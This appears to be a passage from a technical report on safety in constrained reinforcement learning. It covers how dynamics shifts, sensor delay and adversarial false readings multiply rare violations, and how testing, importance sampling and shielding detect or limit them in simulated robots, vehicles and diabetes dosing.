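Where recovery weakens also matters. As the noise becomes small, exits concentrate at the boundary point with the lowest barrier. Losing control authority on the way to that point multiplies the exit rate, but the same loss elsewhere may have no effect until it makes the barrier at another point the lowest.

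Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, built a filter that checks actions only near the safety limit. The policy acts freely when the robot can't reach an obstacle in one step. When the robot is closer, the filter predicts the results of several candidate actions and picks among the safe ones. Its predictions come from a model that it keeps fitting to the robot's recent motion. These checks ran 7 to 29% of the time, depending on the task. The filter reduced violations under unfamiliar friction, mass and gravity, though the changes tested were much larger than a few per cent.

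Delay weakens recovery in a different way. It can arise while the policy waits for a reading, computes an action or waits for the motor to respond. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) treats all three as one late observation because only the total delay matters for the decision.

A delayed reading does most harm when the vehicle is moving steadily outwards, which is how it usually reaches the limit. In a system like this one, the most likely path outwards is the usual return path in reverse. The vehicle returns from 4 through 3.6 and 3.24, so it typically moves out through 3.24 and 3.6 to 4. With a delay of two steps, the policy still receives a reading of 3.24 when the vehicle is at 4, and corrects by 0.32 units instead of 0.40. On a similar path at a deviation of 0.5, the correction would be only 0.01 units too small.

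One step of delay, a tenth of a second, raises the average of x² to 1.11 and makes violations 2.2 times as frequent. Two steps raise the average to 1.22 and make violations 4.8 times as frequent, while the return falls to 98.78. Delay is therefore easier to notice in the average than a weak motor is. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) points out that a constrained MDP can include this risk as a cost, for example on the gap between vehicles in a convoy. The constraint then covers the delays present in training, which may be shorter than those on the road.

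A delay does not always make a robot less safe. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated car that drives to a series of goals past hazards, with 10,000 episodes for each setting. An episode counted as a safety failure if its total cost exceeded 100. For a policy trained with a cost constraint, a delay of five steps lowered the average return from 23.4 to 18.6, but safety failures also fell slightly, from 3.0% to 2.6%. This may be because a car that reaches fewer goals passes fewer hazards. The paper's text calls this policy unreliable under delay, but its table of failure rates contradicts that.

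### Errors in what the policy sees

The biased sensor has the same effect on the vehicle's true position as a steady side wind that pushes it 0.05 units per step. The sensor would record the displacement caused by a wind, but when the sensor itself is biased, the recorded position stays centred on zero with a variance of 1. A return and a violation rate calculated from the vehicle's logs would therefore be exactly the nominal ones, and only an independent measurement can reveal that the vehicle crosses the true limit 3.7 times as often.

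Sensor errors of the same size can have very different effects, depending on how long they last and whether someone chooses them. The table compares errors with a typical size of 0.5.

| Sensor error | Return | Violation factor |
|---|---|---|
| Random, independent at every step | 98.99 | 1.1 |
| Random, drifting over about ten seconds | 98.77 | 4.8 |
| Constant | 98.75 | 3.7 |
| At most 0.5, chosen at every step to push the vehicle outwards | about 98.5 | about 5 |

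Observation errors that are independent from step to step almost cancel out. The policy corrects only a tenth of the deviation it reads, so an error of 0.5 moves the vehicle by 0.05, and the next error is as likely to move it the other way. This adds only 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 to the noise variance of 0.19. A lasting error moves the vehicle in the same direction many times, and these movements add up. The drifting error does more harm than the constant one because its size varies and sometimes exceeds a full unit. Those periods contribute a disproportionate share of the violations.

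An adversary can do more harm than random errors by always choosing the direction that makes the policy correct too little. In this example it does only modestly more harm than a constant bias, because the policy responds in proportion to every reading and has no especially weak point. A neural network, however, can change its action abruptly between two similar readings, and an attack like the one Liu and colleagues used can search for such places and exploit them.

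Theoretical bounds often cover only the adversarial case. Ying and colleagues bound the change in expected return under false observations by

(γ / (1 − γ)) × D × (value range) + (2 / (1 − γ)) × D × (largest reward).

D is the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the policy's action probabilities for the true reading and for the false one. The corresponding distance in the bound for dynamics shifts depends on the environment alone, but D also depends on the policy, so training can reduce it by making the policy respond more smoothly to readings. The second term appears because a wrong action also changes the immediate reward. If the policy picks a single action for each reading, any error that changes that action, even slightly, makes D equal 1, and the bound becomes uninformative.

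In the experiments of GS and colleagues, observation errors did far more damage than changes in the dynamics. Random noise scaled to 5% of each sensor's range raised the car's safety failures from 3.0% to 14.2%. Failures were 2.9% with action noise at twice that level, and stayed between 2.7% and 3.5% when mass or friction changed by 25%. The observation noise also cut the return from 23.4 to −0.8, so the car could hardly do its task.

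The same noise had the opposite effect on a four-legged robot with a speed limit. Under one policy, safety failures dropped from 97.5% to none, while the share of episodes in which the robot failed its task rose from 16% to 86%. The robot probably stayed under the limit because the noise left it hardly able to run.

GS and colleagues also tested what they call adversarial noise on the car. At a level of 6%, this noise left safety failures at 3.1%, whereas uniform random noise at 5% raised them to 11.7%. An adversary with the same range should do at least as much harm as random noise. The attack may not have searched for harmful readings, or its bound may have been on a different scale from the random noise, so the result is weak evidence that the policy can withstand an adversary.

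### From one step to a whole episode

Safety requirements often concern a whole journey, so the per-step probability has to be converted. If each step independently has a probability h of a violation, the chance of at least one in T steps is

1 − (1 − h)^T.

With h = 63 per million and T = 1,000, this gives 6.1%. The true probability for the lane-keeping vehicle is lower, because its violations come in runs.

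A better approximation counts *excursions*, which begin when the vehicle goes outside the safety limit and end when it comes back in. The nominal vehicle starts about 42 excursions per million steps, and they last 1.5 steps on average. When the feedback coefficient rises to 0.92, the vehicle starts about 183, and they last nearly 1.8 steps on average. The 5.1-fold rise in unsafe steps therefore comes from 4.3 times as many excursions, each about 17% longer on average.

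Excursions are much closer to independent than steps are. Berglund cites a theorem by the mathematician Martin Day that, in the small-noise limit, the time until an exit has an exponential distribution. The reason is that the system forgets where it started long before it leaves, so the chance of an exit in the next minute does not depend on how long it has already run safely. The excursion rate can therefore take the place of h in the formula:

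| Episode length | Nominal, per episode | Feedback 0.92, per episode | Difference | Violation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps (100 seconds) | 4.1% | 16.7% | 12.6 points | 4.0 |
| 10,000 steps (17 minutes) | 34.5% | 84.0% | 49.5 points | 2.4 |
| 100,000 steps (2.8 hours) | 98.5% | nearly 100% | 1.5 points | 1.0 |

These values are slightly too high, since a vehicle that has just come back inside is more likely than usual to go out again.

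When violations are rare, the per-episode probability is close to h × T, so the violation factor per episode is nearly the same as the factor for excursions. In longer episodes, many of the extra excursions occur in episodes that already contain one, so they don't increase the number of episodes with a violation. The factor therefore shrinks towards 1, although the road is equally dangerous in all three rows. An experiment with long episodes, or with a policy that already fails in a third of its episodes, can produce a small violation factor even when the change makes the vehicle leave its lane more than four times as often.

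## Why optimised policies run close to the constraint

The lane-keeping vehicle has so far had a fixed policy, which leaves part of its allowance unused. It is outside the limit in 63 steps per million, while the requirement permits 100. Now let the policy choose its speed u as well, measured relative to the nominal speed. Suppose the vehicle earns 100u for the distance it covers, still loses the average of x squared, and wanders more at higher speed, so that the standard deviation of x equals u. (All numbers for the vehicle, and any others without a source, are calculations for this report.)

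Return increases with speed throughout the practical range, and it includes no reward for keeping violations below the allowed rate. An optimiser therefore raises the speed until violations reach that rate, at u = 1.028. The return rises from 99.0 to 101.8, a gain of less than 3%, while violations rise by more than half, to 100 per million steps.

### Tempting problems

Liu and colleagues call a constrained problem *tempting* if some policy that breaks the cost limit earns a higher return than every policy that respects it. The vehicle's problem became tempting when the policy could choose the speed. At a fixed speed, staying near the middle of the lane earns the most and is also safest, so a limit that this behaviour already meets has no effect. Any problem stops being tempting if the limit is loose enough.

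Their Lemma 2 states that the optimal policy of a tempting problem has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit. The proof mixes two policies. Suppose the limit is 5, a cautious policy has a return of 500 and a cost of 1, and a reckless one has a return of 600 and a cost of 41. Before each episode, the controller chooses between them at random, following the reckless policy with probability 0.1. The expected cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 41 = 5, exactly the limit, and the expected return is 510. The cautious policy was therefore not optimal, and a similar mixture beats any other policy whose cost is below the limit.

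The controller has to remember the draw for the whole episode, which a policy that sees only the current state cannot do. Liu and colleagues therefore prove the lemma for a larger class of policies that have this memory. They add that this memory is unnecessary in most environments, because the achievable pairs of return and cost form a connected set. Connectedness guarantees that some ordinary policy has a cost equal to the limit, but not that this policy is the best.

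The lemma also concerns only the average cost over episodes. In the example, that average is 5, but nine episodes in ten have a cost of 1 and one in ten has a cost of 41.

### Breaking the limit and multiplying a rare probability

If a policy has no slack, any change that raises its expected cost puts it over the limit. This is a different problem from the multiplication of tail probabilities, and either can occur without the other. A robot with a cost of 5 under a limit of 5 breaks its requirement when the cost rises by only 2%, to 5.1. A robot with a cost of 0.01 under the same limit stays within it even after a fiftyfold rise.

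Optimising the vehicle's speed hardly changes the factor by which stronger gusts multiply its violations. At the new speed, gusts 10% stronger raise violations from 100 to 405 per million, a factor of 4.0 compared with 4.4 at the old speed. But at the old, slower speed, gusts could strengthen by 2.8% before violations reached 100 per million, whereas at the new speed any increase takes violations above that level.

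### Why the return gives no warning

Let θ now stand for the parameters of the policy, such as the weights of a neural network. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change of θ raises the expected return J fastest, and ∇J_C is the same for the expected cost J_C. If the two gradients pointed in different directions at the optimum, the part of ∇J at right angles to ∇J_C would give a way to raise the return at no extra cost. If they pointed in opposite directions, the optimiser could raise the return and lower the cost at once. At an optimum on the cost limit, therefore,

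∇J = λ ∇J_C, with λ > 0.

The number λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, the return gained per unit of extra cost that the limit allows. After any small change of the policy,

change in return ≈ λ × change in cost.

This applies to sensor errors because a policy that acts on false readings is a different policy in the same environment. If the reading is always half a unit too high, the controller takes the action that the original policy would have taken in a state half a unit higher. Errors in carrying out the actions also amount to a change of policy. If the optimiser could have made the same small change, a disturbance that raises the cost must also raise the return.

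Suppose the vehicle's speedometer reads 1% low, so it drives 1% too fast. Its return rises from 101.8 to 102.8, and violations from 100 to 117 per million. If the speedometer reads 5% low, the return rises to 106.8 and violations to 211 per million. An operator who monitored only the return would think the vehicle had improved.

For large disturbances, the formula gives only an upper limit on the gain in return. Liu and colleagues show that mixing policies makes the set of achievable pairs of return and cost convex. A straight line of slope λ touches this set at the optimum, and no policy lies above the line. The return can therefore rise by at most λ times the rise in cost, but it can rise by less or fall. For the speedometer that reads 5% low, the upper limit is 7.0 points and the actual gain is 5.0. The return of GS and colleagues' simulated car collapsed under the same sensor noise that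 multiplied its safety failures.

The argument also assumes that the policy is optimal. Imperfect training can leave a policy where some small changes raise J_C and lower J. The argument does not cover changes in the dynamics either, because they alter J and J_C themselves and the optimiser could not select them. For example, gusts that are 5% stronger cause the same 211 violations per million as the faulty speedometer, but they lower the return by 0.1.

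### Attacks that raise the return

An optimal policy has the highest return of any policy that keeps its cost within the limit, so false readings that raise its return must push its cost over it. Liu and colleagues show this without approximation. They therefore tested an attack that chooses false readings to maximise expected return, and compared it with one that maximises expected cost.

They ran both attacks on the car, drone and ant. The run task is the fast drive between two boundaries. In the circle task, the robots earn reward for following a circle that extends beyond the safe region, so cutting the circle short is safer but earns less. The training method, PPO-Lagrangian, adjusts the penalty on cost to keep average cost near a limit of 5 per episode. Each component of a reading could be wrong by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the others, in the simulator's units. The table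 gives average return and cost over 50 test episodes for each of five training runs.

| Task | No attack: return, cost | Return-maximising attack: return, cost | Cost-maximising attack: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 561, 0.2 | 625, 184 | 625, 184 |
| Drone, run | 346, 0.0 | 359, 79 | 340, 79 |
| Ant, run | 703, 1.3 | 714, 121 | 693, 66 |
| Car, circle | 447, 1.3 | 296, 89 | 248, 39 |
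| Drone, circle | 707, 4.6 | 122, 20 | 153, 24 |
| Ant, circle | 187, 4.5 | 232, 81 | 186, 67 |

The return-maximising attack raised the return in four tasks, by between 2 and 24%, while the average cost far exceeded the limit. In the car's run task, the cost was 184 in an episode of 200 steps, so the car was breaking a rule almost constantly while its return was 11% higher than normal. In the other two tasks, the return fell by 34 and 83%, which any operator would notice.

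These results show that a policy can have plenty of slack in normal operation and still lose all of it to small false readings. They do not directly test Lemma 2, because all six policies still had slack before the attack, with average costs below 5, and the attacks were far too strong for a first-order approximation.

When Liu and colleagues chose false readings to minimise the return in four of the tasks, the return fell by 12 to 57%, but the average cost stayed between 0 and 1.2. Anyone who tests robustness only by trying to reduce the return could therefore wrongly conclude that such a policy is safe.

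Policies trained with a different algorithm, FOCOPS, had the same weakness. In the car's circle task, the return-maximising attack raised the FOCOPS policy's return from only 304 to 383 and its cost from 0 to 49. The same attack cut the PPO-Lagrangian policy's return by a third, so the effect on return depends on the trained policy as well as the task.

### What adversarial training recovered

Liu and colleagues then trained new policies on false readings and required them to meet the cost limit under attack. They widened the range of errors gradually, because a strong attack at the start can keep the robot from exploring. The table shows the policies trained against the return-maximising attack.

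| Task | Return without attack | Change from ordinary training | Cost under return-maximising attack | Cost under cost-maximising attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 498 | −11% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Drone, run | 226 | −35% | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| Ant, run | 596 | −15% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Car, circle | 275 | −39% | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Drone, circle | 358 | −49% | 2.4 | 6.8 |
| Ant, circle | 123 | −34% | 3.0 | 5.7 |

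The training removed most of the cost the attacks had caused, but three of the six policies still exceeded the limit of 5 under one of the two attacks. The training also reduced return substantially, whether or not the robots were attacked.

A policy that meets the limit under the worst possible false readings also meets it under all others in the same range. This guarantee covers a policy trained against the cost-maximising attack only if the attack finds those worst readings. The practical attack had not found them, because it relies on a learned estimate of future cost and a limited search. The policies trained against it stayed below 5 under the same attack in all six tasks, but five of them exceeded 5 under the return-maximising attack, with costs of up to 13.5.

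Liu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the cost under attack. The bound grows with the size of the errors and with how sharply the policy responds to them, but it is very loose. With their discount factor of 0.995 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, it permits the discounted cost to rise by up to 8.6, more than the whole allowance, even if no false reading changes the policy's action probabilities by more than 0.0001 in total variation distance.

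Later evidence confirms the weakness but gives less support for adversarial training as a remedy. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) considers an attacker who cannot inspect or query the controller and has only recordings of its safe behaviour and a similar environment to practise in. This attacker could still cause safety violations. Adversarial training protected the controllers inconsistently, while training the policy to act similarly on true and false readings reduced the violations under attack. Liu and colleagues had found nearly the reverse. In their tests, the second method preserved the return but left most robots unsafe. The two studies used different attackers, so neither defence has a clear advantage.

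### Small data errors in linear programs

Optimisation researchers met the same problem much earlier in linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear objective under linear constraints. At the optimum, many constraints usually have no slack. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) examined 90 problems from NETLIB, a public collection of linear programs, to see what happens when the data are slightly wrong.

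One constraint in the problem PILOT4 requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.4. Many of its coefficients, such as −15.79081, look like measurements that nobody could know to seven digits. In 1,000 trials, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski changed each of these coefficients at random by up to 0.1% and checked whether the published optimum still met the constraint. The constraint failed half the time, and in 18% of trials the shortfall was more than 150% of the required value. They give an average violation of 125%, which must refer to the trials that failed, because errors in the two directions would otherwise cancel. The worst combination of errors produced a violation of 450%.

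A constraint with no slack should fail half the time, since random errors are as likely to push the sum down as up. The violations are large because the uncertain terms add up to about 105,000 in absolute value, almost all of which cancels against the rest of the constraint. An error of 0.1% in those terms can therefore reach 105, several times the required 23.4.

*Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) reports that, with random errors of only 0.01%, the optimum of 13 of the collection's 90 problems broke at least one constraint by more than half of its required value. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then computed solutions that allow for errors of 0.1%, and these lost at most 1% of the objective.

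Robustness worsened performance more in another of their examples, an antenna of 40 rings designed to send as little energy as possible in unwanted directions. The optimal design had a leakage level of 0.018 with no errors in the ring settings, but errors of up to 0.1% raised it to between 97 and 536. A robust design kept the level near 0.07 even with errors of 2%, but this is almost four times the optimal design's error-free level. For a framework of elastic bars, by contrast, the robust design was only 0.2% less rigid than the optimal one under the intended load. The optimal framework deformed 17 times as much under an unexpected load one hundredth the size of the intended one.

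How much return a policy gives up for safety depends on how quickly the objective worsens as the solution moves away from the constraint. The lane-keeping vehicle would have to drive 9% slower to withstand gusts 10% stronger, and would lose about 9% of its return. The adversarially trained robots lost between 11% and 49%, although part of that loss may come from the difficulty of training against an attack rather than from the added safety.

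### How optimisation selects simulator errors

Every simulator overestimates the risk of some policies and underestimates the risk of others. When it underestimates a policy's risk, the policy appears to be further within the safety constraint than it is, and the optimiser uses this apparent margin to increase return.

Suppose engineers compare 100 steering styles for the lane-keeping vehicle, all equally safe in reality at the same speed. The simulator's estimate of each style's spread has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2%. For each style, the optimiser raises the speed until the simulated violation rate reaches 100 per million steps, then keeps the fastest style. This is the one whose spread the simulator underestimates most, typically by about 5%. It drives at 1.08 times the nominal speed and is actually outside the limit in about 220 steps per million.

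A larger search makes this worse. The winner's true rate rises from about 163 per million with 10 styles to about 274 with 1,000, although the simulator is equally accurate in all three cases.

Measuring the return on the road would not expose the error. The winner of the 100 styles earns about 107 points there, almost exactly what the simulator predicted and more than the 101.8 of a correctly simulated style. Its extra speed is real, and the additional wandering lowers the return by only about a tenth of a point.

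The example assumes that the errors for different styles are independent. If the simulator misjudged every style by the same amount, comparing more of them would do no further harm. Training a neural network falls between these two cases, because it compares a huge number of policies but neighbouring ones share most of their errors. In the vehicle's case, a second simulator with unrelated errors would reveal most of the discrepancy, because the optimiser did not select the policy for that simulator's errors.

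## What tests can detect and what experiments have measured

A second simulator or a road test can expose an unsafe policy only if it runs long enough for violations to occur. A few hundred episodes usually give a good estimate of the expected return, but they reveal little about a violation that happens once in a thousand episodes. (All numbers without a source in this section are calculations for this report.)

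### How many episodes a test needs

If the return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 10% of its mean, the average over 100 episodes estimates the expected return with a standard error of about 1% of the mean. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of episodes, which here is 10% / √100 = 1%.

The same 100 episodes are much less informative about violations. If each episode independently contains a violation with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. Seeing none in n episodes therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only values of p above about 3/n. After 100 episodes without a violation, the true probability could still be 3%.

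By the same formula, a test needs about 3/p episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. Measuring an increase can take many more, because the engineer has to compare counts from two environments.

| Nominal violation probability per episode | Episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one violation | Episodes in each environment to detect a fivefold rise | Episodes in each environment to detect a doubling |
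|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 300 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 230,000 |

The last two columns assume an 80% chance of detecting the rise and a 5% chance of a false alarm. At a nominal violation rate of 1 in 1,000, a fivefold rise means about 3 violations in the nominal environment and 15 in the shifted one. If no violations occur in the nominal test, the data put no upper limit on the violation factor.

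An episode of the lane-keeping vehicle lasts 100 seconds, so 30,000 episodes take 35 days of continuous driving. Short tests usually miss a rise in the probability of a violation. If that probability rises from 1 to 5 in 1,000 per episode, a test of 100 episodes in the shifted environment has a 61% chance of containing no violation.

Counting time steps instead of episodes does not solve the problem, because unsafe steps occur in clusters. A hundred episodes of 1,000 steps contain 100,000 steps, but if a vehicle leaves the road once and stays off it for 100 steps, those steps amount to one piece of evidence. Too few training runs can also hide a violation. If a training method produces an unsafe policy one time in ten, three training runs will all produce safe policies 73% of the time, no matter how many episodes each policy completes.

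### When the return reveals the change first

A small drop in return can be easy to detect when return varies little between episodes. When the lane-keeping vehicle's feedback weakens from 0.90 to 0.92, its return falls by only 0.24 points. The standard deviation between episodes is just 0.14 points in the nominal environment, so about ten episodes in each environment would reveal the drop. The same change raises the per-episode violation probability from 4.1% to 16.7%, which would take about 90 episodes in each environment to detect.

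Most robots face different routes, goals or traffic in each episode, which makes the return much noisier. If the vehicle's return had a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting the same drop would take about 28,000 episodes in each environment, while detecting the change in violations would still take about 90.

In a simulator, engineers can remove much of this noise by replaying the same routes and gusts in both environments and comparing the returns episode by episode. If this removes 99% of the variance of the difference, 280 pairs of episodes are enough to detect the change. But the difference in return doesn't measure how dangerous the change is. The weak steering motor lowered the return by only 0.02 points but made violations five times as frequent.

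### Counting near misses

Because violations are rare, testers might count near misses instead. The nominal vehicle is more than 2.5 units from the middle in 1.24% of steps, about 200 times as often as it exceeds the limit of 4.

This works well if the whole distribution widens. When the gusts grow 10% stronger, the share of steps beyond 2.5 units rises to 2.30%. An engineer who knows that the distribution is normal can correctly calculate from this share that the standard deviation is now 1.1 and that the vehicle is outside the limit in 277 steps per million.

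The method fails for the weak motor because the motor limits the steering only beyond 2.5 units. The share of time spent beyond that distance rises only from 1.24% to 1.40%. The same calculation then gives 85 violations per million steps, but the true number is 329. Near misses predict violations only if the vehicle behaves as the engineer assumes between the near miss and the limit.

### Making rare violations common

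*Importance sampling* draws outcomes from an artificial distribution q in which violations are common, and then corrects for this. Each violating outcome x counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x), where p is its probability density in the environment of interest. The violation probability is

P(A) = E_q[ 1_A(x) p(x)/q(x) ],

where 1_A(x) is 1 if x is a violation and 0 otherwise, and E_q is the average over draws from q.

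For example, a standard normal variable has a 32 in a million chance of exceeding 4. Ordinary sampling needs about 3.2 million independent draws to estimate that chance with a standard error of 10%. If the draws come from a normal distribution with mean 4 instead, half of them exceed 4, each such draw x gets a small weight of exp(8 − 4x), and 450 draws give the same precision.

The estimate is valid only for the distribution p used in the weights. Suppose the spread on the road is 20% larger than in the simulator. The 450 draws still give about 32 in a million with a standard error of 10%, but the true value is 429 in a million. The engineer can correct the estimate by reweighting the same draws, but only if the new distribution is known.

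Even with correct weights, a sampler can badly underestimate the violation probability if it rarely draws the deviations that cause most violations. Suppose a steady side wind holds the lane-keeping vehicle half a unit to the right of the middle, so that 99% of its violations occur on the right, and engineers tune the sampler to produce large deviations to the right. Then the wind turns and holds the vehicle half a unit to the left. The true violation probability is still 236 per million steps, but a few hundred correctly weighted draws on the right give an estimate of only 3.4 per million. The standard error would be misleadingly small, because the draws almost never include a violation on the left.

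The weight of a whole episode is a product over all its time steps, so it varies enormously between episodes. If the sampler pushes the vehicle outwards by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation at each of 1,000 steps, the average weight is still 1, but a typical weight is 0.007. A few episodes with very large weights then determine the estimate.

*Splitting* estimates the violation probability in stages, without weights. Whenever a simulated run passes an intermediate deviation, such as 2 units, the simulator saves its state and starts several copies from there with fresh noise. It does the same at 3 units and so on up to the limit. The estimate is the product of the fractions of runs that pass from each stage to the next. If one run in ten passes each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million. With 1,000 independent runs at each stage, its relative standard error is 23%. Ordinary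 sampling would need about 18 million runs for the same precision.

Splitting requires copying a system's state in the middle of a run, which is possible only in a simulator, so the fractions hold only for the simulated dynamics. If motor wear affected the dynamics only at large deviations, the early fractions would stay almost unchanged and the last ones would rise. Engineers reusing old results would then have to repeat the stages closest to the limit.

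An adversarial failure search uses an optimiser to look for starting states or disturbances that cause a violation. Liu and colleagues used such a search to generate the false readings in their experiments. The search can find a failure that a million random episodes would miss, but it does not measure how often that failure will happen. It also has to learn from failures, and a safe policy rarely fails. Earlier versions of the policy fail more often and can indicate where to look, though the finished policy may have different weaknesses. A search in the nominal simulator cannot find failures that occur only in a shifted environment.

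### Why safer policies learn less about danger

Violations are also scarce during training. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that learn to predict danger from the policy's own experience. As the policy becomes safer, it meets fewer violations, so its predictions become less accurate, which can make the policy less safe. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a policy that collects more reward also collects more examples of how to earn it.

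Their measure of danger at a state x is F(x) = E[γ^N], where N is the number of steps until the first violation and γ is the discount factor. F is 1 if the state already violates the limit and close to 0 if a violation is far off. To estimate it, the learner runs the policy K times from x and averages γ^N. If N has mean μ and standard deviation σ, Yang and colleagues prove that

expected relative error ≤ |ln γ| σ / √K + (ln γ)² σ² / γ^μ.

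Both μ and σ tend to grow as violations become rarer, and the bound grows with them. A larger bound does not prove a larger error, since the bound may be loose, but a simple case suggests that the error grows too. Suppose violations occur at random at a constant rate, with γ = 0.99 and K = 100. The standard error of the estimate is 6% of F if a violation takes 100 steps on average to occur, 22% if it takes 1,000 steps, and 71% if it takes 10,000.

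The proof that a safer policy has a larger σ relies on stronger assumptions. It covers states that are far from a violation but from which the policy will eventually reach one, and it requires the distance to the violation to shrink with probability at least one half at each step. The lane-keeping vehicle does not meet this requirement, because its steering usually brings it back when it is well off centre. The constant-rate calculation does not need the requirement, so the effect probably also occurs in cases the theorem does not cover.

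As a remedy, Yang and colleagues train another policy, the *dual policy*, to violate the limit as much as possible while acting similarly to the main one. The dual policy collects half of the training data once over 95% of recent states count as safe. Importance sampling corrects for the difference between the two policies. Its weights are products over many steps, which is one reason the dual policy has to stay close to the main one.

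The method was tested on 14 simulated robot tasks, with five training runs each. Without the dual policy, fewer than 1% of the stored samples were violations in nearly all tasks. With it, the proportion was about ten times as high in most tasks, although the total number of samples was the same. Prediction errors also became much smaller in the four tasks where predictions were compared with true values over 100,000 states. Of the nine methods compared, this one had the lowest average cost and nearly the highest return.

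The dual policy searches for failures, which are then used in training. It is suitable only for a simulator because it crashes on purpose. The main experiments trained and tested the policies in the same environment, so they do not show whether training on more dangerous states also helps a policy handle a change in the environment. There is some reason to expect that it does, since such a change more often puts the policy in states that a very safe policy rarely encountered in training.

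### Eight algorithms on unfamiliar patients

The diabetes study by Kwon and colleagues is one of the few that compare safety before and after a change without an adversary. Its simulated patients have type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, or type 2 without one, and each group includes children, adolescents and adults. The policy recommends insulin doses and meals every five minutes. It cannot observe how quickly a patient absorbs food or how strongly the patient reacts to insulin.

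For each of these nine groups, Kwon and colleagues trained on one patient and tested on nine others. Training episodes lasted one day, and test episodes lasted seven. A note in the appendix indicates that the tests on the training patient also lasted seven days. If so, the change of patient is the main difference between the two results.

They measured *time in range*, the percentage of time for which blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, and a *risk index*, which rises as glucose leaves the normal range and penalises low values more than high ones. The targets for a good policy were a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. The table gives averages over three training runs. The last column uses these averages to give the ratio of time out of range for unseen patients to time out of range for the training patient.

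| Algorithm | Time in range, training → unseen | Risk index, training → unseen | Factor for time out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% → 76.7% | 4.09 → 5.72 | 1.8 |
| CUP | 89.4% → 77.7% | 3.27 → 5.88 | 2.1 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% → 75.4% | 3.50 → 6.27 | 2.1 |
| CRPO | 84.9% → 74.5% | 4.12 → 6.14 | 1.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% → 75.2% | 4.07 → 6.23 | 1.7 |
| RCPO | 83.0% → 74.1% | 4.70 → 6.40 | 1.5 |
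| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% → 74.4% | 4.80 → 6.60 | 1.5 |
| PCPO | 36.7% → 38.8% | 20.34 → 19.97 | 0.97 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patient but neither on unseen patients. The eighth, PCPO, had already failed in training, so its performance had little room to drop.

Performance and safety worsened together, because time in range is both the purpose of the treatment and a measure of its safety. The result is therefore not an example of violations multiplying while the return stays steady. Kwon and colleagues show the return only in graphs, where it rises and falls with time in range. Violations were also common. With CPO, glucose was out of range 12.7% of the time even for the training patient, and that share could grow at most about eightfold. The change in environment was also large, since the simulated children alone weigh between 24 and 46 kilograms.

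Dangerously low blood sugar is closer to a rare safety violation. For unseen patients under CPO, Kwon and colleagues report low-glucose event rates of 12.4% for type 1 diabetes, 8.8% for type 2 with a pump and 16.5% for type 2 without one. Across all eight algorithms, the rates range from 6% to 21%. The study doesn't report these rates for the training patients, so readers can't calculate a violation factor from it. PCPO is the worst policy, but it has the lowest rate in two of the three types of diabetes because its patients' glucose is so often too high. It would therefore appear to be among the safest policies if the only safety limit were on low glucose.

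The exact size of the drop is uncertain. The appendix gives CPO's time in range for unseen patients by type of diabetes, and the three values average 80.0%, not 76.7%. With the higher figure, the drop from the training patient would be 7 percentage points instead of 11.

### A filter that predicts blood glucose

Kwon and colleagues then added a *shield*, a filter that checks the policy's recommendations as the policy runs. A learned model predicts the patient's glucose over a chosen horizon for every meal size combined with each of the doses the policy is most likely to recommend. The model adapts to each patient by fitting a weighted sum of learned glucose curves to recent measurements. If the predicted glucose leaves a safe band, the shield makes that combination at least 148 times less likely relative to the others, but does not rule it out.

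The lower edge of the band is 80, which is 10 above the clinical limit of 70 to allow for prediction errors. For example, if the model overestimates glucose by more than 10 at most 5% of the time, any combination the shield accepts keeps glucose above 70 over the horizon with a probability of at least 95%. This guarantee applies to one horizon, not to a whole week.

It also depends on how accurate the model is for unseen patients. In the main comparison, the average error over two hours is 2.8. An appendix table for unseen patients, also labelled mean absolute error, gives values from 8 to 30, with five of nine groups above 10. If both use the same unit, the margin is smaller than the average error for those five groups. The appendix values may be mislabelled squared errors, which would fit the other results better.

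The shield still helped in most cases. For type 2 patients with a pump, it raised CPO's time in range from 82% to 95% and cut low-glucose events from 8.8% to 3.9%. For type 1 patients, it cut CPO's low-glucose events from 12.4% to 5.5%. A simpler shield with fixed rules cut them further, to 1.8%, but raised high-glucose events from 0.3% to 7.1% and worsened the overall risk index. The predictive shield also made some results worse. With PPO-Lagrangian on type 1 patients, for example, high-glucose events rose slightly, from 2.0% to 2.4%.

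The predictive check switches off when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small measurement errors in that range made it overreact. The policy therefore runs without this check just above the clinical limit, where a mistake matters most. Below 60, fixed emergency rules take over.

### Robots with hidden parameters

In their 2025 study of adaptive shielding, Kwon and colleagues checked actions only near the limit. During training, they multiplied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7. The tests used factors between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5 and also added obstacles, so the result reflects a change in the task as well as in the dynamics.

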